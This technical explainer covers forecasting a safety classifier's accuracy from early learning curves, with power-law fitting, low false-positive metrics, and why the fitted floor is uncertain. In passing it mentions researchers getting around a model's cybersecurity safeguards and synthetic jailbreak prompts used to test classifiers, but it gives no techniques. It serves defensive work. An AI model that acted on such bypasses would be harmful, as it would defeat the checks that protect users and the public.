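# Forecasting how accurate a safety classifier can become from its early learning curve

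## Safety classifiers, learning curves and the reason to forecast them

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a text, an image or a conversation is harmful or an attempt at misuse. Social networks use these models to check what users post, and AI companies use them to check what users ask a chatbot and what it writes back. The models learn from labelled examples, which people or other models have already sorted into harmful and harmless. More examples usually make a better classifier. But good labels are slow and expensive to get, so a team often has to make decisions about a classifier when it has only a small part of the data it hopes to have.

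Learning-curve forecasting, a method that goes back to 1993, is meant to help with those decisions. The team trains the classifier on samples of several sizes from the data already collected, measures how the error falls as the samples grow, fits a curve to those few points and extends it. The extended curve estimates the accuracy the classifier would reach with the full dataset and the accuracy it would approach with unlimited data.

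### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most safety classifiers produce a score and then turn it into a decision. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) describes how this works at Meta. The model receives a written policy and a piece of content, such as a user's profile with its name, bio and recent posts, and estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. The system treats the content as a violation if that probability is at or above a threshold, which the team sets using labelled examples held out of training.

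Classifiers that guard AI models against misuse do a similar job on a different kind of input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses smaller AI systems to screen requests to its model Claude Fable 5 for, among other things, attempts to get help with dangerous biology. When the biology classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Classifying these requests is hard because harmful and beneficial work can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and people with bad intentions can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

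A safety classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless input and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses. Technical papers often use recall, which is one minus the false negative rate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are harmful. The invented figures below compare one classifier at two thresholds with a system that never flags anything.

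| Threshold | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 20% | 5% | 93.5% |
| 0.2 | 5 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 5% | 20% | 81.5% |
| Never flag | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more harmful inputs but raises 135 more false alarms. Accuracy drops by 12 percentage points, yet a company worried about weapons might well prefer the lower threshold in the second row. The useless system in the third row is more accurate than the one in the second only because harmful inputs are rare. A forecast of accuracy therefore means little without the threshold and the mix of inputs, and for many safety uses the quantity worth forecasting is the false negative rate at a tolerable false positive rate.

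Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The post also reports that, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

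### What depends on these classifiers

Access to some of the strongest AI models now depends on classifiers of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards had become robust enough. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, along with the files and search results the model reads.

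When Fable 5 launched in June, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic wrote that the alternative, waiting until the safeguards had improved much further, would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had also rewritten the rules on what the classifier should block, so the 85% reflects both changes and can't be read as a fall in the error rate.

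The narrowing has continued. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The company still presents them as the condition of release, writing in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they allow it to offer Fable to all users.

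OpenAI, too, delayed parts of its Astra model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Safety classifiers were only one layer of those protections, alongside refusals trained into the model and detection of abuse after the fact, so the delay can't be attributed to classifiers alone. But a developer with a finished model and an unfinished classifier would benefit from an estimate of how good the classifier will get and how much more data that will take.

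### The learning curve

A learning curve gives a classifier's expected error as a function of the number of training examples. The word "expected" matters here. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the research, define the curve through two averages. Draw a random training set of n examples, train the classifier on it, and take its average error over all the new inputs it might meet. Then average that result over every random training set of size n that could have come up. In symbols, with A for the training procedure, Sₙ for a random training set of size n and R for the error on new inputs:

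e(n) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ]

The second average, over training sets, is needed because the result depends on which examples are drawn. A set of 200 examples may happen to include the unusual cases that matter, or it may contain 200 near-copies of the same insult. Nobody can train on every possible set, so in practice a team trains on a handful and averages the results.

Many engineers use "learning curve" for a different plot, of error against training time, in which the model goes over the same examples repeatedly. Viering and Loog call that plot a "training curve". The two are easy to confuse because both slope downwards and flatten out. A flat training curve means that the model has learned about as much as it will in this run from, say, 500 examples, but it doesn't show how much the error would fall with 5,000.

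To extend a learning curve beyond the data, one needs a formula for its shape. The usual choice is the power law with offset:

e(n) = a + b·n^(−α)

The floor a is the error that remains however large n becomes. The rest of the formula is the error that more data can remove. The coefficient b scales this error, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as n grows.

If a = 0.04, b = 1 and α = 0.5, the error with 100 examples is 0.04 + 0.10, or 14%. With 400 it is 9%, and with 1,600 it is 6.5%. Each fourfold increase in data halves the gap between the error and the floor. If α were 0.25, halving the gap would take a sixteenfold increase, so a small mistake in estimating the exponent can lead to a very large mistake in how many labels to buy.

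Viering and Loog find that the power law with offset often fits measured curves well. They also describe studies in which an exponential or another shape fits better, and conclude that no single formula holds everywhere. The power law with offset is a reasonable first guess that a team should check against its own data.

The definition of the curve also assumes that all training and test examples are independent random draws from one source. For a safety classifier, this means that the pilot data, later training data and inputs after deployment all have the same mix of content, labelled by the same standard. This is usually called a stable distribution. Real systems violate the assumption in several ways. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, for instance, some requests that had been off limits became acceptable, so old and new labels no longer described the same task. Attackers also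 violate it when they change their wording after learning what gets through.

### Three meanings of "best accuracy"

People who ask how accurate a classifier can get may have any of three quantities in mind.

Planned-size accuracy is the forecast accuracy for the dataset the team plans to collect. With the numbers above and a plan for 2,500 examples, the formula gives an error of 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, or 94% accuracy.

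The accuracy ceiling is the accuracy this one classifier design would approach with unlimited data from an unchanged distribution. It equals 1 − a, here 96%. No real dataset reaches it, and gains near the ceiling take many more examples. Getting from 94% to 95% would take 10,000 examples, four times the number planned.

The task itself also limits how accurate any classifier can be. Even the best possible classifier will make some errors if the input doesn't determine the label, as when two people send the same question with different intentions, or when trained reviewers would label the same post differently. Statisticians call the error that remains the Bayes error. A design's ceiling can be well below the accuracy that the Bayes error allows, and we can't tell how far below from the learning curve alone.

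Viering and Loog include a case, worked out by Peterson, that is simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input with value x belongs to the harmful class with probability x. (The reading of the classes as harmful and harmless is added here; Peterson's problem is abstract.) The classifier is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Its learning curve is

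e(n) = 1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

The nearest-neighbour rule is about 65.6% accurate with ten training examples, and its accuracy rises to only 66.7% with unlimited data. A much simpler rule, which flags every input above one half, is right 75% of the time, and no rule can do better. The nearest-neighbour rule falls short because it copies its neighbour's label even when that label was the less likely one for that input. Someone who saw only its learning curve could correctly conclude that more data would barely help this design, but not that 67% was the most the task allowed.

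A theoretical result in the same review supports the same conclusion. Amari and Murata studied classifiers that output probabilities, measuring error by cross-entropy, which is especially high for confident mistakes. For a standard way of fitting such models, the expected loss on new data approaches H₀ + d/(2n), where d is the number of adjustable parameters. This is a power law with offset in which α is 1, and the curve has this form whether or not the family of models contains the true pattern. The floor H₀ is the loss of the closest model in the family. If the family contains the true pattern, this is also the best loss that anyone could achieve.

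### Why forecast before the data are complete

The practical reason to forecast a learning curve is the time it takes to label data. Liu and colleagues describe the process at Meta. Policy staff first label a few hundred representative examples, which set the standard for everyone else. They then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The trained reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Labels often need several rounds of review and correction, and each round adds several weeks. Getting from a few hundred seed labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold.

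A team with 300 seed labels that wants 3,000 needs another 2,700, which takes nine weeks at 300 a week. With two months of reviewer training and a round or two of corrections, the full dataset is perhaps five months away. But the team can fit a learning curve at the start, using the seed labels. If the curve levels off far below the accuracy the product needs, the team can try another model or clarify the policy before paying for most of the labels. If accuracy is still rising steeply, the case for hiring reviewers is stronger. Viering and Loog cite uses of the same reasoning in machine translation and medicine, where examples are also costly to collect.

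This example extrapolates tenfold from a very small seed set, so the forecast could be badly off. The seed set may also be a poor base because it isn't a random sample of what users post. Policy staff pick the examples to illustrate the rules.

Some safety classifiers can be trained without waiting for human reviewers to label examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In automated tests on 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the classifiers cut the attackers' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When examples are this easy to produce, the number of labels matters less, and developers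 spend more of their time writing the rules and testing the result. They can also quickly measure the learning curve at large training-set sizes. But if the test examples are synthetic too, the curve forecasts accuracy on model-written text, and real users may write quite differently.

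## Measuring the early part of the curve

Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish the true learning curve, which nobody can observe, from the empirical one, which is a set of estimates at chosen training-set sizes, called anchors. A forecast can use only the empirical curve, so any error in its few points carries over into the extrapolation, usually magnified.

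### From pilot data to a set of points

Suppose a team has 4,000 labelled training examples and hopes to collect 40,000. Before training anything, it sets aside a test set, and it scores every classifier on that set. If the team used a new test set for each training-set size, error might fall only because the later test items were easier.

Test items must not appear in the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. No prompt appears in more than one of their training, validation and test sets (the validation set is for choosing settings and thresholds). Near-copies cause much the same problem as exact copies, so if the pilot data contain ten versions of one dangerous question, all ten should go on the same side of the split. A random split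 is fine if the distribution is stable, but a team that expects drift would split by date.

The anchors are 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, each double the last. Under a power law with offset, each doubling shrinks the removable part of the error by the same factor, so spacing anchors by equal ratios is more informative than spacing them by equal steps. These anchors cover a sixteenfold range, while five evenly spaced ones from 800 to 4,000 would cover only a fivefold range. The wider range helps because the forecast has to extend to ten times the largest anchor.

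The number of anchors needed depends on how regular the curve is. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves for tabular data, has eight anchors per doubling. At some point, about 14% of its curves either got significantly worse with more data or improved at an increasing rate instead of a slowing one, and sparser anchors would have missed some of these irregularities. Some occurred because the last batch of training examples at certain sizes contained only one or a few items, which made the neural network train badly. For ordinary curves, extra anchors add little. In *Estimation of Predictive Performance in High-Dimensional Data Settings using Learning Curves* (2022), going from 10 sizes to 20 hardly changed the estimates. Five or six anchors will often be enough, with an extra run at a neighbouring size if one point looks odd.

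The team then repeats each anchor with new random draws, because one sample of 250 may be lucky. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, split the variance between runs at size n into two parts:

σ²(n) = σ₀² + s²/n

The constant part σ₀² comes from the random starting weights and the optimisation. The other part comes from which examples were drawn, and it shrinks as n grows. Small anchors therefore need the most repeats, but they also take the least compute to train. Keeping the share of harmful examples the same in every draw removes another source of noise. If 10% of the pilot data are harmful, a plain random sample of 250 contains 25 harmful examples, give or take 5.

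Repeats become less informative towards the top of the range. Two random draws of 2,000 from the same 4,000 examples share half their contents on average. At 4,000 there is only one possible draw, so repeats can vary only the starting weights and the order of the examples. The spread measured at the largest anchors, which matter most for the extrapolation, therefore understates how much results would vary across fresh datasets. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) reports a related problem with small datasets. Averaging over many rounds of cross-validation, in which the same examples take turns as training and test data, did not reliably recover the shape of the curve.

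### Retuning, leakage and cost

The best training settings for a classifier, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, depend on how much data there is. If the team tunes them once at 4,000 examples and reuses them at 250, the classifier trained on 250 examples does worse than it could. This makes the measured curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, saw this happen when they varied the size of the model rather than the dataset. On SQuAD 1.1, a reading-comprehension test, retuning at every size raised the R² of a fitted power law (the share of the variation that the fit accounts for) from 0.83 to 0.998 and changed the exponent from 0.30 to 0.22. On three of the nine tasks, the fit was better without retuning. But a clean fit to badly tuned small models is still no use for forecasting,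 because the final model won't be badly tuned.

More generally, the team should follow the same procedure at every anchor that it will use with the full dataset. Kramár and colleagues found that their classifiers varied a lot with the random starting point, so they trained many and kept those that did best on validation data. A team that plans to pick the best of twenty runs at the end should also pick the best of twenty at 250 examples.

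Leakage is easier to miss. Many classifiers need preprocessing, such as filling in missing values or rescaling each input feature by its average. If the team computes those averages from all 4,000 examples, a classifier trained on 250 of them has also benefited from the other 3,750. Yan and colleagues accept this for choosing between models when all the data are already available, but not for estimating how much data a task needs. In their database, leakage significantly changed 8–15% of curves when the preprocessing included rescaling and 1–2% when it didn't. With a text classifier, the team could make the same mistake by building the vocabulary from the full pilot set, or by reading all 4,000 examples before writing the instructions for a model that is meant to learn from only 250.

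These numbers multiply, so five anchors, ten repeats and eight combinations of settings require 400 training runs. *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (2023) describes a procedure with 50 sizes and 100 draws at each, or 5,000 runs, which is reasonable for a small statistical model but impractical for a large language model. People often reduce the number of runs by tuning once per anchor instead of once per draw. Hoiem and colleagues went further and chose the initial learning rate on a single subset, adjusting only its schedule at each size.

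Finally, the team averages the results at each anchor. It should also keep the individual results, because fitting the curve requires their spread. It should save the classifier's score for every test item so that the team can switch metrics later without retraining.

### Accuracy is the wrong thing to plot

A system that never flags anything scores higher on accuracy as harmful inputs become rarer. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, it is 99.9% accurate, while a classifier that catches 95% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones is about 99% accurate.

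When only one input in 1,000 is harmful, the false positive rate has to be very low. Among a million inputs, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful inputs catches 950 of the 1,000 present. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 harmless inputs, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. At 0.1%, it flags 999 harmless inputs, and about half its flags are correct. Such rates are realistic, since Anthropic set the thresholds of several later constitutional classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. One version flagged only 0.05% of live traffic.

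A more useful curve therefore shows recall at a fixed false positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for hidden instructions that hijack a model, reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for this reason. The team has to reset the threshold for each trained classifier using harmless validation items, because a score of 0.8 from a classifier trained on 250 examples may not mean the same as 0.8 from one trained on 4,000.

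### How noisy the better metric is

Recall at a strict threshold is noisy. With 10,000 harmless test items and a true false positive rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false positives is 10. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3, which is a large uncertainty at 30% of the expected count.

| Harmless test items | False positives at a 0.1% rate | False positives at a 1% rate |
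|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 ± 1 | 10 ± 3 |
| 10,000 | 10 ± 3 | 100 ± 10 |
| 100,000 | 100 ± 10 | 1,000 ± 31 |

The same calculation gives a more favorable result for recall. If the classifier catches 95% of 500 harmful test items, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 1 percentage point. Halving that error takes four times as many harmful items, about 2,000.

The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable for counts this small. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, uses Wilson intervals, which remain reliable when a rate is close to zero. For 10 false positives in 10,000 harmless items, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For none in 1,000, it runs from zero to 0.38%, so flagging none of 1,000 harmless items doesn't show that the false-positive rate is as low as 0.1%.

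The two kinds of noise also combine. The team sets its threshold where about 10 of 10,000 harmless validation items score above it, so the threshold depends on a few unusual items. If the true false positive rate at that threshold is 0.07% or 0.13% instead of 0.1%, the team measures recall at the wrong false positive rate. The resulting error is larger when recall rises steeply as the threshold loosens.

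Averaging over more training runs reduces the noise from random training draws, but it doesn't remove error from the test set, because every run uses the same one. Part of that error shifts all the anchors together, which does little harm to comparisons between them but does move the fitted floor. Wrong labels in the test set also move the floor.

Harmless test inputs are easy to collect because almost any random input is harmless. But if one input in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 harmful inputs, as many as the false positives expected at a 0.1% false positive rate. Someone therefore has to check the inputs the classifier flags to tell the two apart. A team that can't collect and check a large test set would do better to forecast recall at a 1% false positive rate and state that it has no forecast at 0.1%.

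### Anthropic's study of low-cost classifiers

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used a metric that reduces the noise problem and also found a reason to be careful about extrapolating loss. The researchers wanted to detect dangerous requests without running a large second model on every prompt. They tried reusing the main model's computation, either by training a linear probe (a very small classifier) on its internal activations or by retraining only its last layers.

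The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons. Of the roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts, about 4,000 were dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, some of which did not appear in training. The other 2,500 were written by people hired to attack an earlier system, and each of these prompts had produced a harmful response. Many of the harmless test prompts were written to look harmful, so false positive rates in the study should be higher than on ordinary traffic.

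To compare classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues plotted each one's ROC curve (recall against false positive rate) with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, and took the area under it. Dividing that area by the width of the scale gives an average recall in which the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They rejected the ordinary area under the ROC curve because it is unreliable at low false positive rates, and recall at a single false positive rate because it is too noisy.

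The first problem can be large. If two classifiers differ by 50 percentage points in recall at every false positive rate below 1% and are identical above it, their ordinary areas differ by at most 0.005, which most people would dismiss as a tie. On the logarithmic scale, their average recall differs by 0.25. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since adopted the same measure and range.

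Averaging over a range doesn't remove all the noise. The main results are averages over three random orderings of the training data. When Cunningham and colleagues retrained between 1 and 16 of the last layers, they found no clear trend, and any gain from extra layers was within the variation between runs. A team that trained each version only once could easily have seen a trend.

Validation loss is the average penalty for wrong or unconfident answers on data like the training data. Most importantly for forecasting, it did not rank the classifiers in the same order as their performance on the test prompts. Retraining one layer of the largest model gave test performance close to that of a separate classifier that takes about a quarter as much compute to run as the main model. But the retrained layer's validation loss was similar to that of much smaller classifiers that did far worse on the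 test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a larger underlying model handles unfamiliar inputs better, an advantage that doesn't show up on familiar data.

So a team that extrapolated the loss curves of two designs and chose the lower one could pick the classifier that is worse against new styles of attack. The team should measure a second curve on attack styles that it keeps out of training at every anchor, and use that curve to choose between designs. Loss may still be useful for forecasting a single design, because the study compared designs at only one dataset size. Within one design, loss and recall may well improve together as data accumulate, which the team can check by plotting one against the other across its anchors. No one in the study attacked these classifiers directly, so even the second curve covers only attacks that people had already invented.

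### Which metrics follow a power law

The evidence for the power law with offset is strongest for loss and plain error rates, and loss is usually the smoother of the two. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) forecast a large language model's scores from those of smaller models and found that noisier tests tended to have larger forecast errors. Replacing accuracy and similar scores with a loss on the correct answer reduced the relative forecast error on 73% of tests. The error in forecasting the average over 30 tests fell from 2.3% to 0.4%, but the error on one reading test rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. Even an accurate forecast of loss does not by itself show how accurate the classifier will be.

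Recall at a low false positive rate is hard to predict from average loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) shows that predictability weakens at each step from a model's raw probabilities to its score on multiple-choice questions. One reason is that the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A two-class classifier avoids this problem because the probability of one class determines the other. But recall at a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the highest-scoring thousandth of harmless inputs, which have little influence on the average loss.

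Loss can also mislead in the other direction, by rising while the metric of interest is still improving. Ivgi and colleagues point out that this can happen when the model becomes more and more confidently wrong about a single test example. They fitted error rates directly, with good results on some tasks and poor ones on others. One of the poorer fits, with an R² of 0.80, was for a test whose metric requires choosing the best confidence threshold afterwards. When they rescored the same models on only the answerable questions, with a metric that needs no threshold, R² rose to 0.92. They suspect that both the metric and the harder task had made the original fit worse.

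Recall at a strict threshold is also hard to fit because it is bounded between zero and one. With very little data it may stay near zero, then rise quickly, then level off. Suppose it is 2%, 14%, 37%, 61% and 78% at the team's five anchors, which gives successive gains of 12, 23, 24 and 17 points. Under a power law with offset, each doubling must bring a smaller gain than the last, so no choice of a, b and α will fit these points well.

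Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found the same S-shape when they plotted test accuracy against computing power, so they fitted a power law to −log(accuracy). In the invented example, the negative natural logarithm of recall halves at every step, from about 4 to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Extending this pattern to 40,000 examples gives 0.025, or a recall of 97.5%.

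Krajewski and colleagues also rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero, and dropped results within five percentage points of chance because they were too noisy. For recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, guessing scores only 0.1%, so the rescaling hardly matters, but under their rule the team would drop its first anchor. Their basic formula implies perfect accuracy with unlimited resources, so a team that wants to estimate an accuracy ceiling needs something like their other version, which allows a lower ceiling for tests that contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions.

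## Fitting the power law and reading off its limit

In 1993, training a new neural network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits took three weeks. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues described how to predict from much shorter runs whether the full run would be worthwhile.

### The 1993 method

Their method uses the training error as well as the test error. The training error is the share of its own training examples that a classifier gets wrong. A small training set is easy to fit, so this error starts low and rises as examples are added, while the test error starts high and falls. In the simplest version of the model, the two approach the same value a at the same rate:

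test error = a + b·n^(−α)

training error = a − b·n^(−α)

The sum of the two errors is 2a at every size, and the difference is 2b·n^(−α). On logarithmic axes, the sum is a horizontal line and the difference is a straight line with slope −α.

Suppose a safety classifier has test errors of 13.9%, 11.3%, 9.5% and 8.2% with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 training examples. These errors follow 0.05 + 2·n^(−0.5), so the true floor is 5% and the accuracy ceiling is 95%. If the 1993 model held, the training errors would be 0.5% at 2,000 examples and 1.8% at 4,000. Each training error and its matching test error add up to 10%, twice the floor. At 500 examples, though, the model would give a training error of −3.9%, which is impossible, so it can only hold for larger training sets.

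Cortes and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Measure training and test error at several intermediate sizes.
2. Plot the logarithms of their sum and difference against the logarithm of the training-set size.
3. Estimate the two straight lines and read off a, b and α.
4. Use these values to extend the curves to the full dataset.

The method still works if the two errors approach the floor from unequal distances, because their difference remains a straight line when plotted and a suitably weighted sum of them is constant.

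Cortes and colleagues tested the method on two digit-reading networks, LeNet and a modified version with extra feature maps. By 12,000 training examples, it was clear that the new network would be more accurate, but not by how much. Using three points on the new network's learning curve, the last at about 12,000 examples, they forecast that its test error at 60,000 would be less than half of LeNet's. They then ran the full training and reported good agreement between the forecast and the measured error. This is encouraging, but it is only one forecast over a fivefold increase in data.

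Some theory also supports the symmetry. In the Amari and Murata result covered in Viering and Loog's review, the training loss approaches its limit from below as fast as the test loss approaches it from above. But many modern networks can memorize their training data. If the training error is zero at every training set size, the sum and the difference both equal the test error, and neither line can be used to estimate the floor.

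### Fitting the test errors directly

The usual method now is to fit the test errors alone, by nonlinear least squares. A computer looks for the a, b and α that minimize

Σ wᵢ·(eᵢ − a − b·nᵢ^(−α))²

where eᵢ is the average error at anchor nᵢ and wᵢ is the weight given to that anchor. For any fixed exponent, this is ordinary straight-line regression of the error on n^(−α), with the floor as the intercept. With one curve and a handful of anchors, a team can simply try a few hundred exponents and keep the best.

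A common shortcut is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the error, but this assumes the floor is zero. Viering and Loog recommend a formula that allows a nonzero floor for many problems.

General-purpose fitting software starts from a guess and improves it step by step, so it can get stuck on a poor solution. In *Learning Learning Curves*, Turan, Tax and colleagues (2025) started each fit of their two main formulas from 100 random points. They still left out 9% of their test curves because at least one of the compared methods had diverged.

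Noisier points should get less weight. The standard weight is one divided by the variance of the average error, so an anchor with twice the standard deviation counts a quarter as much. Some researchers weight all points equally, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) does for models that process images and text. The scale on which the errors are compared can matter more than the weights. In *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026), the data span more than four orders of magnitude. A least-squares fit to the raw losses would depend almost entirely on the two or three smallest models and give no information about the floor, so the study fits the logarithm of the loss instead, keeping the floor in the formula. The errors in the example here differ by less than a factor of two, so taking logarithms would make little difference.

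Most people also put bounds on the parameters. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) keeps the floor between 0 and 1 for classification and the exponent between 0 and 3. Bounds rule out absurd answers such as a negative error rate. But if the fitted floor is exactly zero only because the bound stopped it from going lower, that isn't evidence that the classifier could become perfect. *Symmetry without a manifold* treats the floor as undetermined when its fitted value is less than a thousandth of the smallest observed loss, and reports a fit without a floor instead.

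Bounds can also bias forecasts. The usual ones stop the fitted curve from rising but don't limit how fast it falls. When the points are noisy, this prevents some overly pessimistic fits but not overly optimistic ones. Laber, Shedden and Yang (2018), in *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems*, simulated pilot studies with 50 examples and forecast the gain from having 200. On average, the power-law fit overestimated the gain in all eight settings, by roughly 40% to 120%. They suspect the bounds caused this, but the true curves may not have been exact power laws, and 50 examples is a very small pilot.

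### Different curves through the same points

Researchers already draw practical conclusions from fitted floors. In *SC3* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, the fitted floors of four models were well above the noise in the laboratory measurements. The study concludes that more data won't close the gap and that the models need better representations of molecules. This reasoning works only if the data determine the floor reasonably well.

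In the running example they don't. The table compares the true curve with two others. The first, 0.691·n^(−0.2575), has no floor and passes through the first and last measured errors. The second, 0.07 + 9.4·n^(−0.786), has a floor of 7%.

| Training examples | True curve (5% floor) | No floor | 7% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
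| 4,000 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| 8,000 | 7.2% | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| 64,000 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 0% | 7.0% |

Both alternatives stay within 0.4 percentage points of all four measured errors. With a test set of 10,000 items, an error rate of 11% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a team could easily fail to tell the three curves apart. At 8,000 examples they differ by only one point, but with unlimited data one levels off at 93% accuracy and another reaches 100%.

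The same thing happens with larger experiments. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied scaling laws, which are similar formulas for how a language model's loss falls as its size, training data or computing power increases. In one synthetic example, they found two curves whose fitting loss (the quantity the software minimizes) was within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the largest scale in the data, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of about 75.

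Standard software doesn't always find the best fit. On four real datasets, a common procedure with thousands of starting points ended with a fitting loss between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore wrote a search that divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting loss that any curve in each box could have, and discards boxes that can't contain a good fit. A version of the search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all the nearly optimal curves. The gap between them shows how much ambiguity remains after bad optimization is ruled out, and only better data can reduce it.

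In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) simulated curves that fall to zero and fitted a power law with offset to a limited stretch of each. The fitted floor ranged from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the curve. These simulations concern resources such as model size and computing power, but the formula is the same. If the true curve isn't a power law with offset, a fit can produce a substantial floor where there is none.

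An uncertain floor can also change which of two designs looks better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared two ways of arranging a language model's layers. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the design that did worse in their experiments appeared to overtake the better one at sizes larger than they had tested. It did not overtake the better one when they assumed both had the same floor. They recommend comparing designs near the measured data, and say that estimates of the floor aren't reliable until the curve begins to level off.

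### Calculating the floor from three errors

A short calculation shows why the floor is so sensitive. Let e1, e2 and e3 be the errors at n, 2n and 4n examples. Under a power law with offset, each doubling multiplies the removable part of the error by the same factor, q = 2^(−α). Therefore

(e2 − a) / (e1 − a) = (e3 − a) / (e2 − a)

Cross-multiplying gives (e2 − a)² = (e1 − a)(e3 − a). After expanding both sides, the a² terms cancel, which leaves

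a = (e1·e3 − e2²) / (e1 + e3 − 2·e2)

This formula is Aitken's delta-squared process, which estimates the limit of a sequence from three successive terms. Here it gives the floor without curve-fitting software. The exponent follows from the same three errors, since q is the second gain divided by the first, or (e2 − e3)/(e1 − e2).

For the errors at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, in percent and to two decimal places:

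a = (13.94 × 9.47 − 11.32²) / (13.94 + 9.47 − 2 × 11.32) = 3.87 / 0.77 ≈ 5.0

The denominator is the difference between two successive gains. The first doubling cuts the error by 2.62 points and the next by 1.85, so the denominator is only 0.77. A small mistake in one measured error therefore changes the denominator by a large fraction.

If the third error comes out at 9.80% instead of 9.47%, a third of a point too high, the estimated floor rises from 5.0% to 7.7%. If it comes out a third of a point too low, at 9.14%, the estimated floor falls to −1.7%, which is impossible because an error rate can't be negative. The next table uses all three versions.

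| Training examples | Third error 0.33 points too low | Third error correct | Third error 0.33 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (measured) | 9.1% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| 4,000 | 7.3% | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| 16,000 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| 64,000 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Unlimited | −1.7% | 5.0% | 7.7% |

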